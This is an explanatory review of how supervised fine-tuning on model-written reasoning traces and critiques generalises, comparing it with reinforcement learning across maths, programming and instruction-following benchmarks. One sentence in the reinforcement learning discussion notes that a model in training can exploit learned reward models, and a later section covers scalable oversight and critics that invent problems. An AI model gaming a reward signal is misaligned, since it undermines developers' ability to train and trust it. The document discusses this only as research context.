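# How Well Fine-Tuning on Model-Written Critiques and Reasoning Generalises

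## What is trained, and what counts as generalising

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on a fixed set of example responses, which the model learns to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People can write the responses, but developers often take them from another language model, usually a stronger one. The model that writes the text is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The text is sometimes just an answer, but a growing share of it is reasoning, which here means either the working that leads to an answer or a critique of an answer from another source.

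Fine-tuning on model-written reasoning is appealing largely because of its low cost. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reasoning model, R1, with large-scale reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned much smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. DeepSeek reports that these models outperform the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

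A student model trained on many worked solutions will probably get better at problems like the ones in its data. It is harder to tell whether the model also gets better at different kinds of problems, because fluent imitation of reasoning can be difficult to distinguish from actual reasoning.

### The objective

Each training example has a prompt and a response. At every position the student assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt and the part of the response that comes before. The loss for one example is

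$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$th token, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, gives the loss in essentially this form. A response token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ to bring the total down, which makes the teacher's exact words more probable.

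The loss formula has no term for whether the answer is right. It weights every token equally, so in a response of several thousand tokens the final answer contributes almost nothing to the total. A developer can discard responses whose final answer fails a check, and the remaining responses are then called verified traces. This filtering changes the data but not the loss formula. The student also predicts every token from the teacher's earlier tokens, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Text written by something other than the model in training is called off-policy.

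Masking prompt tokens out of the loss is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate loss weights between 0 and 1 and trained five models on three datasets at 35 weightings each. The usual weighting (0 for the prompt, 1 for the response) never had the best average score, and the best weighting beat it by an average of 6.55% in relative terms. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since it compares the best of 35 runs with a single fixed one, and some of the gap would appear by chance. Most work on reasoning and critiques still masks the prompt.

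### One problem as four training examples

The formats are easiest to compare on a single problem, adapted here from one in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023). Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet and needs to cover a floor that measures 11 feet by 15 feet. How much more carpet must Jesse buy?

| Format | Prompt (no loss) | Response (every token carries loss) |
|---|---|---|
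| Answer only | The problem | 149 square feet. |
| Rationale | The problem | Area is length times width, so the floor is 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 of them. 165 − 16 = 149 square feet. |
| Long trace | The problem | Floor area first. 11 × 10 is 110 and 11 × 5 is 55, so 165. Add the 16, which makes 181. Wait, Jesse already owns that carpet, so it comes off. 165 − 16 = 149. Check: 149 + 16 = 165, and 165 / 15 = 11. The answer is 149 square feet. |
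| Critique | The problem, then a wrong solution: "11 + 15 = 26, and 26 − 16 = 10, so 10 square feet." | The solution adds the two sides, but area is their product. 11 × 15 = 165, and 165 − 16 = 149. Verdict: incorrect. |

Each token of the false start in the long trace ("add the 16") counts as much in the loss as each token of the correction after it, so the student is trained to write the false start too. In the critique example, the wrong solution is in the masked prompt, so the student is not trained to write it unless the weighting gives the prompt some loss. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) uses this layout, with a question and an unchecked response as input and a critique by OpenAI's GPT-4o as the target. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the responses in the paper's main dataset correct, so many of the critiques end in approval.

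Hsieh and colleagues used rationales differently from the way the table shows. They trained the student on two separate tasks, predicting the answer and writing the rationale, with a prefix on the input to indicate which one to do. The total loss is the answer loss plus a constant times the rationale loss. After training, the student writes only the answer, so the rationales have shaped its parameters but it has no written reasoning to draw on when it answers.

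Reinforcement learning (RL), the usual comparison, would need only the problem and the number 149. The model writes its own attempts, a rule scores each one, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of four reach 149, those two get +1 and the failures get −1. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lin, Sang and colleagues note in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that this is one reason RL can stall on hard tasks without good demonstrations to start from. In R1's first stage, the rules scored attempts by matching the answer, running the code and checking the format. *Reinforcement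 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that DeepSeek avoided learned reward models there because a model in training can find ways to exploit them. The text in RL is on-policy, meaning that the model in training wrote it. Researchers disagree on whether this makes RL's gains generalise better than those of SFT.

### Origins, and an early warning

Trained critics predate most of this work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to find flaws in summaries of short texts. People wrote the critiques in the training data, so the models were imitating human critics. The passage, topic and summary were masked, so the loss covered only the critique.

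Hsieh and colleagues were among several groups who then turned to model-written rationales. Their teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and their smallest student had 220 million. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student trained with rationales on an eighth of the data beat one trained on answers alone with all the data. On another benchmark, a 770-million-parameter student beat PaLM. These results concern how much data and how large a model a task needs. Each student was trained and tested on a single task, so the experiments do not show whether the rationales would help with others.

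The warning came the same month from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the results with ChatGPT's own answers, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. But across benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the fine-tuned models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

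The students had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the model used a list 13% of the time before fine-tuning, and the student trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. This was close to ChatGPT's own consistency, since it used a list again on a second try 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The scope of the warning depends on the data behind it. The training text was chat with little worked reasoning, and one of the main tests, Natural Questions, asks for facts about people and things that have Wikipedia pages, which a student cannot work out by reasoning if it never stored them. The R1 students of 2025 trained on a different kind of text and were tested on a different kind of ability, so their success doesn't refute the finding. The lesson about measurement has held up better. Raters without expertise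 could not tell style from ability, but the difference showed up in a targeted test.

In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained models on those alone. On the real Natural Questions test, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 17 to 22 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 27, while ChatGPT scored 31. So whether imitation worked depended on how near the test was to the training data, and "near" needs a definition.

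### Which shift a claim refers to

A test case is in-distribution if it is drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in some particular way. Claims that a model "generalises" often omit how the test cases differ from the training data, and at least five kinds of difference are in use.

Lin and colleagues test two of them with games. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and in General Points the player combines four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. They reword the instructions by training with the commands up, down, left and right and testing with 1, 2, 3 and 4, or by training with the jack, queen and king worth 10 and testing with all three worth 5. They make the instances harder by training on a six-by-six grid with one box and testing on a ten-by-ten grid with two, or by dealing five cards instead of four.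 A student that fails when the commands are renamed has tied its answers to the wording of the prompt, whereas one that fails on the bigger grid may only have reached the limit of its skill.

When people say that reasoning transfers, they usually mean that it transfers to a new subject. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, train on 20,480 mathematics problems with long verified traces and test on programming, graduate-level science and broad academic knowledge. It is hard to say how far these tests are from the training, because many science questions need algebra and the student's pretraining data already included both code and science.

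Critics face two further shifts, because they read a response as well as a question. One is a change in the scoring scheme. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested Prometheus, a judge (a critic whose main output is a score or a preference) trained to grade one response at a time. On tests of that kind, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the reference scores. When it had to pick the better of two responses, its accuracy on one test set was 25%. Accuracy rose to 54% when the researchers let it grade each response separately and compared the grades, so a good part of the low accuracy was due to the output format.

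The source of the responses can also change, as it does whenever a new model comes out. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat the questions and responses given to a judge as draws from separate distributions, so that they can change one and keep the other fixed. They trained judges on answers from weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%. On those problems, accuracy fell for every judge and every training method.

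A fall like that doesn't prove that transfer failed, because strong models' answers might be harder for anyone to judge, so Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the strong answers and compared both groups of judges on the same test. Similarly, a low problem-solving score on a new subject may only mean that the subject is hard, so it is more informative to compare the same student's scores on that subject before and after training.

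### Gaining an ability and keeping one

That comparison can show a decline. After training on the chat data, the 7-billion-parameter model of Gudibande and colleagues dropped from 17 to 10 on Natural Questions, which means it had become worse at producing facts it could produce before.

Ren and colleagues distinguish acquisition (new generalisation) from retention (whether existing abilities survive), and object that many comparisons of SFT with RL measure retention and then draw conclusions about generalisation. Which of the two a test measures depends heavily on the starting model. If a model has already been trained to follow instructions, testing that skill after further SFT mostly measures retention. For a base model, which has only been pretrained, the same test mostly measures acquisition. Ren and colleagues start from base models for roughly this reason. A single run can still improve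 one ability and weaken another. After one pass through their mathematics data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics and worse at following instructions.

"Gaining" is also ambiguous. Gudibande and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies most of a model's abilities and that a modest amount of fine-tuning teaches it to use them. On that view, a student that improves at physics after training on algebra may have learned a way of working that applies to both, or may have learned to use physics it already knew. A benchmark score alone does not distinguish the two.

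### Why oversight depends on transfer

Developers can often check a problem solver's new answers, but evaluating a critic is harder because people most want one where they cannot check the answers themselves. Saunders and colleagues trained critics to address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model on work that is too hard for people to evaluate.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. When a summary contained a flaw its author had planted, readers with the model's help caught it 45% of the time, against 27% without. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that critics can also invent problems, but in the summary experiment the share of valid critiques hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without). The passages were longer than any in the critic's training data, and the researchers noticed no decline in its critiques.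 The change in length was a real but mild shift, because the task was still to find flaws in summaries.

In the intended use, the gap is wider and changes as training proceeds. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a small model criticise a larger one and train the larger one on the result, in repeated rounds. After each round the larger model makes new kinds of error, which the critic then has to handle. Their evidence that a weak critic can help at all is only suggestive. On sixty competition problems, critiques from a model that could solve 40% of them raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. The gain was much larger on an instruction-following test, where the share of prompts solved in at least one of sixteen tries rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. But the share was still 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques chosen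 because they had turned a right answer wrong, so most of that gain probably comes from the second attempt rather than the critique's content.

The extreme case is a task with no answer key. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider research tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One option is to train on an easier task and count on transfer. For example, a model might be trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then be good at designing an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. But nobody can measure this transfer directly without already being able to grade the harder task. So they suggest trying the approach on problems whose answers somebody knows, either questions that experts can grade but laypeople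 cannot, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends.

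## Whether training on reasoning traces transfers to other subjects

Mathematics is a popular subject for reasoning data because its problems have definite answers that a program can check. Most users want other things from a model, so the value of the training depends on whether a student trained on thousands of worked maths problems also gets better at programming or science, and whether it still follows instructions as well as before. Two groups trained the same base model on traces from the same teacher and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

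### The case against transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, collected 47,000 maths problems and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on them in two ways. One was SFT on verified traces from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other was RL with GRPO. They ran SFT for 1.5 epochs (passes through the data) to match the RL run. The scores below are percentages.

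| Test | Content | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition maths | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME25 | Competition maths | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Mixed maths | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad maths | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
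| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting invented information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Outside maths, the RL student improved on all eight tests and the SFT student got worse on six. The SFT student's drop in programming is perhaps the strongest evidence against transfer, because programming needs the step-by-step work that the traces demonstrate. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" came from Chu and colleagues' 2025 study of simple games, and these results seemed to extend it to realistic tasks.

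Huan and colleagues found a similar split among published models. All nine SFT models in their comparison did worse than their starting models on the last four kinds of test in the table, which the researchers call non-reasoning tasks, while five of six RL models did better. This evidence is weaker because seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six RL models started from base models. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B dropped from 80.0 to 47.7, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model of the same size and family, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were nearly equal, so the difference between the drop and the rise comes almost entirely from their starting scores. The controlled experiment avoids this problem because both of its students had the same starting point.

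### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise each model with a Transferability Index, which divides its average relative gain on a group of other tests by its average relative gain in maths. For a group $g$ of $n$ tests,

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s'_i}{s_i} - 1\right), \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{maths}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ before training and $s'_i$ the score after it. A positive index means that other scores rose along with maths scores.

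The SFT student's relative changes on the four non-reasoning tests are −0.83 (CoQA), −0.44 (MC-TACO), −0.39 (IFEval) and −0.94 (HaluEval), with a mean of −0.6475. Its relative changes in maths are +3.00, +2.98, +0.41 and −0.10, with a mean of 1.5705. The index is the first mean divided by the second, times 100, which gives −41.2. The RL student's index on the same tests is +29.3.

Because every change is relative to the starting score, a test on which the base model did badly can outweigh the others. ACPBench went from 10.7 to 68.6, a relative gain of 5.41, while the other three tests in its group changed by +0.31, −0.26 and −0.07. Calculated from the table's scores, the group's index is +85.7 for SFT and +83.9 for RL, which puts SFT slightly ahead even though RL scored higher on three of the four tests. (The paper prints +68.6 and +79.6, which do not match its own scores.) Without ACPBench,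 the index is −0.5 for SFT and +15.0 for RL. It is also doubtful that ACPBench measures much planning here. The questions are multiple choice and 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, so the base model may often have failed to give an answer in the expected form, and learning to do so would raise the score a great deal.

A small gain in maths also distorts the index. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT student on responses that Qwen3-32B wrote with its long-reasoning mode off. Its average relative loss on the non-reasoning tests was 0.45, smaller than the first student's 0.65. But it gained only 0.18 in maths, so its index is −250, six times as bad as the first student's. The individual scores are a safer guide than the index, and among them the main evidence against SFT comes from LiveCodeBench and the non-reasoning tests.

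### Whether drift explains the losses

To explain the losses, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training changed the model. The first measure uses hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes as the model reads a text. They ran the model on a set of test questions before and after training, reduced the states in each layer to two dimensions by principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and averaged the coordinates over all layers. The shift is the distance between the averages before and after training.

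The other main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the models' predictions for the next token. In its standard form it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $t$. It is zero when the predictions agree exactly. On IFEval prompts, the RL student diverged from the base model by only 0.019, against 0.283 for the SFT student trained without long traces.

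RL clearly changes the model less than SFT does, but the hidden-state figures are poor evidence that a larger shift causes the losses in performance. On maths questions, the shift was 19.2 for the SFT student with long traces and 8.5 for the RL student. On the non-reasoning tests, where their scores differed most, the shifts were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9. The SFT student without long traces shifted by 113.7 on those tests, yet did better on three of the four than the student with them. Qwen3-14B, the developer's finished version of the same base model, had shifted even more (129.8, with its thinking mode off) and had the best scores on those tests, so a large shift can evidently accompany improvement as well as damage.

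In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request word for word first. The RL student did so and wrote the email. The SFT student, which had learned to write long traces but not when to stop, reasoned in circles about the instructions for more than 3,000 tokens and never produced a proper email.

### A longer run

Ren and colleagues report that this kind of failure is common early in training and can go away later. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 verified maths traces, also from Qwen3-32B, with the same peak learning rate as Huan and colleagues (the learning rate sets the size of each update). After one epoch, the AIME24 score had risen from 14.7 to 44.3, while IFEval had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3. GPQA was only 44.6, compared with a base-model score that the paper gives as 41.8 in one table and 44.1 in another.

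They then planned a run of eight epochs, or 640 updates, and tested the student during training. The results below are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Updates | Epochs | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 800 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 14,700 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 21,400 |
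| 80 | 1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 18,800 |
| 160 | 2 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 16,600 |
| 320 | 4 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 13,400 |
| 480 | 6 | 54.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 | 12,800 |
| 640 | 8 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 12,600 |

The scores drop sharply within a quarter of an epoch, then recover and pass the base model's. In the paper's main run, LiveCodeBench rises from 37.5 to 55.1, and GPQA rises from 44.1 (in the main table) to 63.3. IFEval takes longest to recover and is still below its starting value after two epochs, so a developer who stopped training then would conclude that maths training harms instruction following.

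Response length helps explain the dip. After 20 updates, the student wrote an average of 28,300 tokens per IFEval prompt. The limit was 32,768, so many responses must have reached it or come close, and an unfinished response is unlikely to be correct. As training continued, responses got shorter and scores rose, so Ren and colleagues propose length as a rough sign of how far learning has progressed. Length and scores match only loosely, since on LiveCodeBench the lowest score came at 20 updates and the longest responses at 40.

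The pattern also appeared with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with programming traces. The student trained on programming reached 60.3 on AIME24, so transfer also worked from programming to maths. Results were less consistent with other base models. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 7.8 to 0.2 on LiveCodeBench and then rose to 43.8, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 42.3 and never recovered. InternLM2.5-20B also finished below its starting point on IFEval. Better reasoning in other subjects is the more dependable result, while the recovery of instruction following seems to depend on the model.

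Ren and colleagues suggest that some reported failures of SFT come from stopping too early. This fits Huan and colleagues' IFEval result fairly well but not their programming result. Huan and colleagues' SFT run made about 138 updates (1.5 passes through 47,000 problems in batches of 512), and their student ended 7.8 points below the base model on LiveCodeBench. Ren and colleagues' student was already 4.5 points above the base model after 80 updates. Training for one epoch at a fifth of the learning rate did lower the LiveCodeBench score to 34.4, so a student that has learned too little can lose programming ability, but Huan and colleagues used the higher rate. The remaining differences between the studies include the choice of problems and how often each was repeated, and neither paper isolates the cause.

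### Why HaluEval gives opposite results

The results differ most on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented information in a text. Two SFT students started from the same base model, but one fell to 2.3 and the other rose to 72.8. Training length can't explain the gap, because Ren and colleagues' student had already reached 76.0 after one epoch.

The answers are yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 suggests that the scoring program usually failed to find a usable answer. Other scores in Huan and colleagues' tables support this reading. The base model, before fine-tuning, scored 35.7, also well below half, though it scored 54.7 in the other study. The finished Qwen3-14B scored 70.7 with its thinking mode off and 5.5 with it on, and turning on thinking mode does not remove a model's knowledge. Both groups used the same evaluation software,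 but one always took the most probable next token and the other sampled with some randomness. They may also have used different prompts or answer limits. Neither paper tests any of these explanations.

IFEval may have a milder form of the problem. In Huan and colleagues' tests, the finished Qwen3-14B scored 90.5 with thinking off and 42.9 with it on, close to the SFT student's 42.3. Ren and colleagues delete the reasoning trace before scoring IFEval, but Huan and colleagues describe no such step. If the trace is scored as part of the response, it can break instructions about length or opening words.

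This can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT student trained without long traces scored just as badly, with 41.4 on IFEval and 3.3 on HaluEval. Ren and colleagues also saw IFEval scores fall after one epoch even with the traces removed, so briefly trained students do lose some ability to follow instructions. The programming result is harder to attribute to scoring, since the finished Qwen3-14B got 81.0 on LiveCodeBench with its thinking mode on, so the scoring there can evidently handle a long trace.

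The two groups' scores for the base model differ by 17 points on MATH500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench, so it helps to check that model's score before the student's. Only score changes within a single study are very informative, and even those can mislead when training changes the format of the answers.

### A rematch with RL

Ren and colleagues also trained the same base model with GRPO on the same problems, with equal batch sizes, response limits and numbers of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. It scored 55.1 on LiveCodeBench against 44.0 for the better of two RL variants, 63.3 against 51.2 on GPQA, and 66.0 against 19.7 on AIME24. On IFEval, SFT scored 68.9 and the RL variants scored 65.9 and 69.7.

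The comparison does not show that SFT is the better method, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not match the two methods on total computation or tokens generated. The SFT student also learned from thousands of full solutions by a stronger model, while the RL student had only the answers. And the RL run was weak compared with that of Huan and colleagues, whose RL student reached 55.7 on AIME24 from the same base model. Huan and colleagues thus compared a short SFT run with a strong RL run, while this study compared a long SFT run with a weak RL run. Both studies find that RL on maths improves programming. The better supported conclusion is that SFT can do so too, given enough training and a capable student.

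### When more training makes transfer worse

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, report nearly the opposite sequence. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on three tasks, including General Points, a card game in which the goal is to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

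Scores under the changed rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140 for LLaMA and 120 for Qwen, then slowly declined until training ended at checkpoints 1,100 and 800 respectively. Meanwhile, loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising on unseen games under the training rule, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

Jin and colleagues then started RL from many SFT checkpoints. For LLaMA on the card game, RL recovered lost ability only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, when the model could solve roughly 40–80% of games under the training rule and its attempts still received a mix of rewards. Even within that range, RL rarely exceeded the early SFT peak. They conclude that earlier comparisons overstated RL's benefit by starting it from an SFT checkpoint that was already past its peak.

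They trace part of the difference to the SFT loss. With the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, the data might contain (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. If a student writes 4 + 10 × (7 − 5), which is also correct, the loss counts its tokens as errors, whereas RL rewards both answers. They also compared the weight matrices at the peak with those at the end. Any matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each one. The strengths hardly changed during training, and restoring the old ones made almost no difference. The directions had rotated, and restoring them in LLaMA's first ten or last five layers recovered much of the lost ability. Restoring them helped Qwen far less, so the finding may not be general.

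Unlike the maths experiments, the card game has a test that contradicts its training data, which probably matters a great deal. Every further example teaches the student that a king is worth 10, which is wrong under the new rule, whereas nothing in a maths trace is wrong for a programming problem. The card game's answers are also short and follow a fixed layout, so the student doesn't have to get through a stage of endless responses.

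Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B on the public Open-R1 reasoning data, a setup closer to ordinary practice. Its average on six out-of-distribution tests fell from 55.3 at the best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of this training. About 85% of the drop came from IFEval (instruction following), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and a safety test. The three tests of science and academic knowledge lost between 1.1 and 1.4 points each. Later RL raised the average to 54.6, mostly through gains on two of the knowledge tests and TruthfulQA. IFEval stayed at 52.3, compared with 61.4 at the peak, so "heals" is too strong a word for instruction following. The size of the initial drop is also a little uncertain, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint by its scores on these same tests, which tends to make it look better than it is. The comparison starts at the peak rather than at the untrained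 model, so it doesn't show whether the training as a whole did harm.

Both accounts can be right, and both patterns appear in an overfitting test by Ren and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base under four schedules, with these final scores.

| Schedule | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 epochs, rate 0.00005, decaying | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 epochs, rate 0.00005, decaying | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
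| 16 epochs, rate 0.00005, constant | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, rate 0.0001, constant | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Doubling the epochs did little harm as long as the learning rate decayed. Under the harshest schedule, IFEval fell from 64.2 to 20.3 in the first 20 updates, recovered to 63.9 by update 320 and fell to 49.5 by the end. LiveCodeBench fell from 37.5 to 16.7, rose to 51.3 and then fell to 30.9. The early dip and the late decline were hundreds of updates apart, and a single test during either one would have understated what the run could achieve. MATH500 fell only from a peak of 93.7 to 90.7, so it would have been a poor indicator of the decline. The score on AIME24, which is harder, fell by about a third from its peak. Responses also grew long again during the decline.

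### Student size

Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models on the same traces for the default eight epochs. Each pair of scores below lists the base model first and the trained student second.

| Student | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per LiveCodeBench response after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 28,900 |
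| 4B | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 22,200 |
| 8B | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 17,200 |
| 14B | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 12,500 |

The smallest student did not even improve at maths. It seems to have stayed in the long-response stage that the largest one left within about an epoch, and one of its responses repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, did rise from 22.0 to 33.7, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

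Some of the effect of model size again comes from whether the model finishes its answer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but both small base models scored about 14%. Part of the 4B student's rise to 37.9% must therefore come from giving a valid answer more often. The 1.7B student scored 9.4% on GPQA after training on the full traces, and 27.1% after training on only the short final write-ups of the same solutions.

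Parameter count alone doesn't determine how much a model gains either. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these students, but its AIME24 score rose only from 1.7 to 16.7, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 12.0 to 47.7. The choice of teacher also matters. Qwen3-8B scored 42.1 on LiveCodeBench after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1, but 31.0 after training on traces from Qwen3-32B.

Luo and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small models. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, training on a limited number of long traces first made the models' responses longer and their maths worse. With more data the models recovered, especially the larger ones. Luo and colleagues varied the amount of data, used models that could already follow instructions and tested mainly maths. Their results therefore support a dip in performance that is linked to model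 size, but provide little evidence about transfer to other subjects.

### Choosing a training length and a student

For a capable student model with about 14 billion parameters and about 20,000 long traces, a sensible first plan is six to eight epochs with a decaying learning rate. In Ren and colleagues' runs, most of the gain came in the first four epochs, and the remaining epochs added 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.4 on GPQA. A run planned for four epochs might not do as well, because its learning rate would decay sooner.

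To check the plan, a developer should save checkpoints from early in the first epoch onward and test each one, along with the original model, on the subjects that matter and on instruction following. The training loss can't replace these tests, as the card game shows. It also helps to record the average response length and the share of responses that hit the token limit. If responses are very long but getting shorter, the run probably needs more time. If they start to lengthen again while scores on hard maths fall, training has gone on too long. The tests used to pick the checkpoint should be separate from those used to report the result.

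It makes sense to choose a student by first comparing the untrained candidates' scores on the target subjects, then running a short pilot with the real traces. If a student still writes close to the token limit after several epochs, it is a poor candidate for long traces, and short solutions or a stronger base model are likely to work better. A small student also saves less computation than its size suggests. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the trained 4B model wrote nearly twice as many tokens per programming problem as the 14B model. It therefore used about half as much computation per answer, and it solved fewer than half as many problems.

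## What a student learns from a reasoning trace

The maths students described so far trained on verified traces. Verification requires an answer key and discards some of what the teacher writes, so it would be useful to know whether students need it. Several groups have tested this by training students on deliberately damaged traces, or on traces that end in a wrong answer, and measuring how much of the usual gain remained.

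### Damaged traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 maths traces with correct final answers, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. They also made altered versions of the traces and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

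| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| The same number of traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

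The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper. Training on the correct traces raised the average by about 12 points from 54.2.

Wrong final answers, missing phrases and random digits all change the content of individual steps. Training on wrong answers tests whether the conclusion has to be right. Randomising digits makes the working false, with lines such as "1 + 1 = 3". Removing "wait" and "let me think again" tests whether those words trigger the useful checking that tends to follow them. Li and colleagues say that such changes have minimal impact, which slightly understates the effect. The student trained on wrong answers kept 73% of the gain, and the one trained with 70% of digits randomised kept 64%. But some of the loss may be chance, since removing a fifth of the phrases gave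 a lower score (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9).

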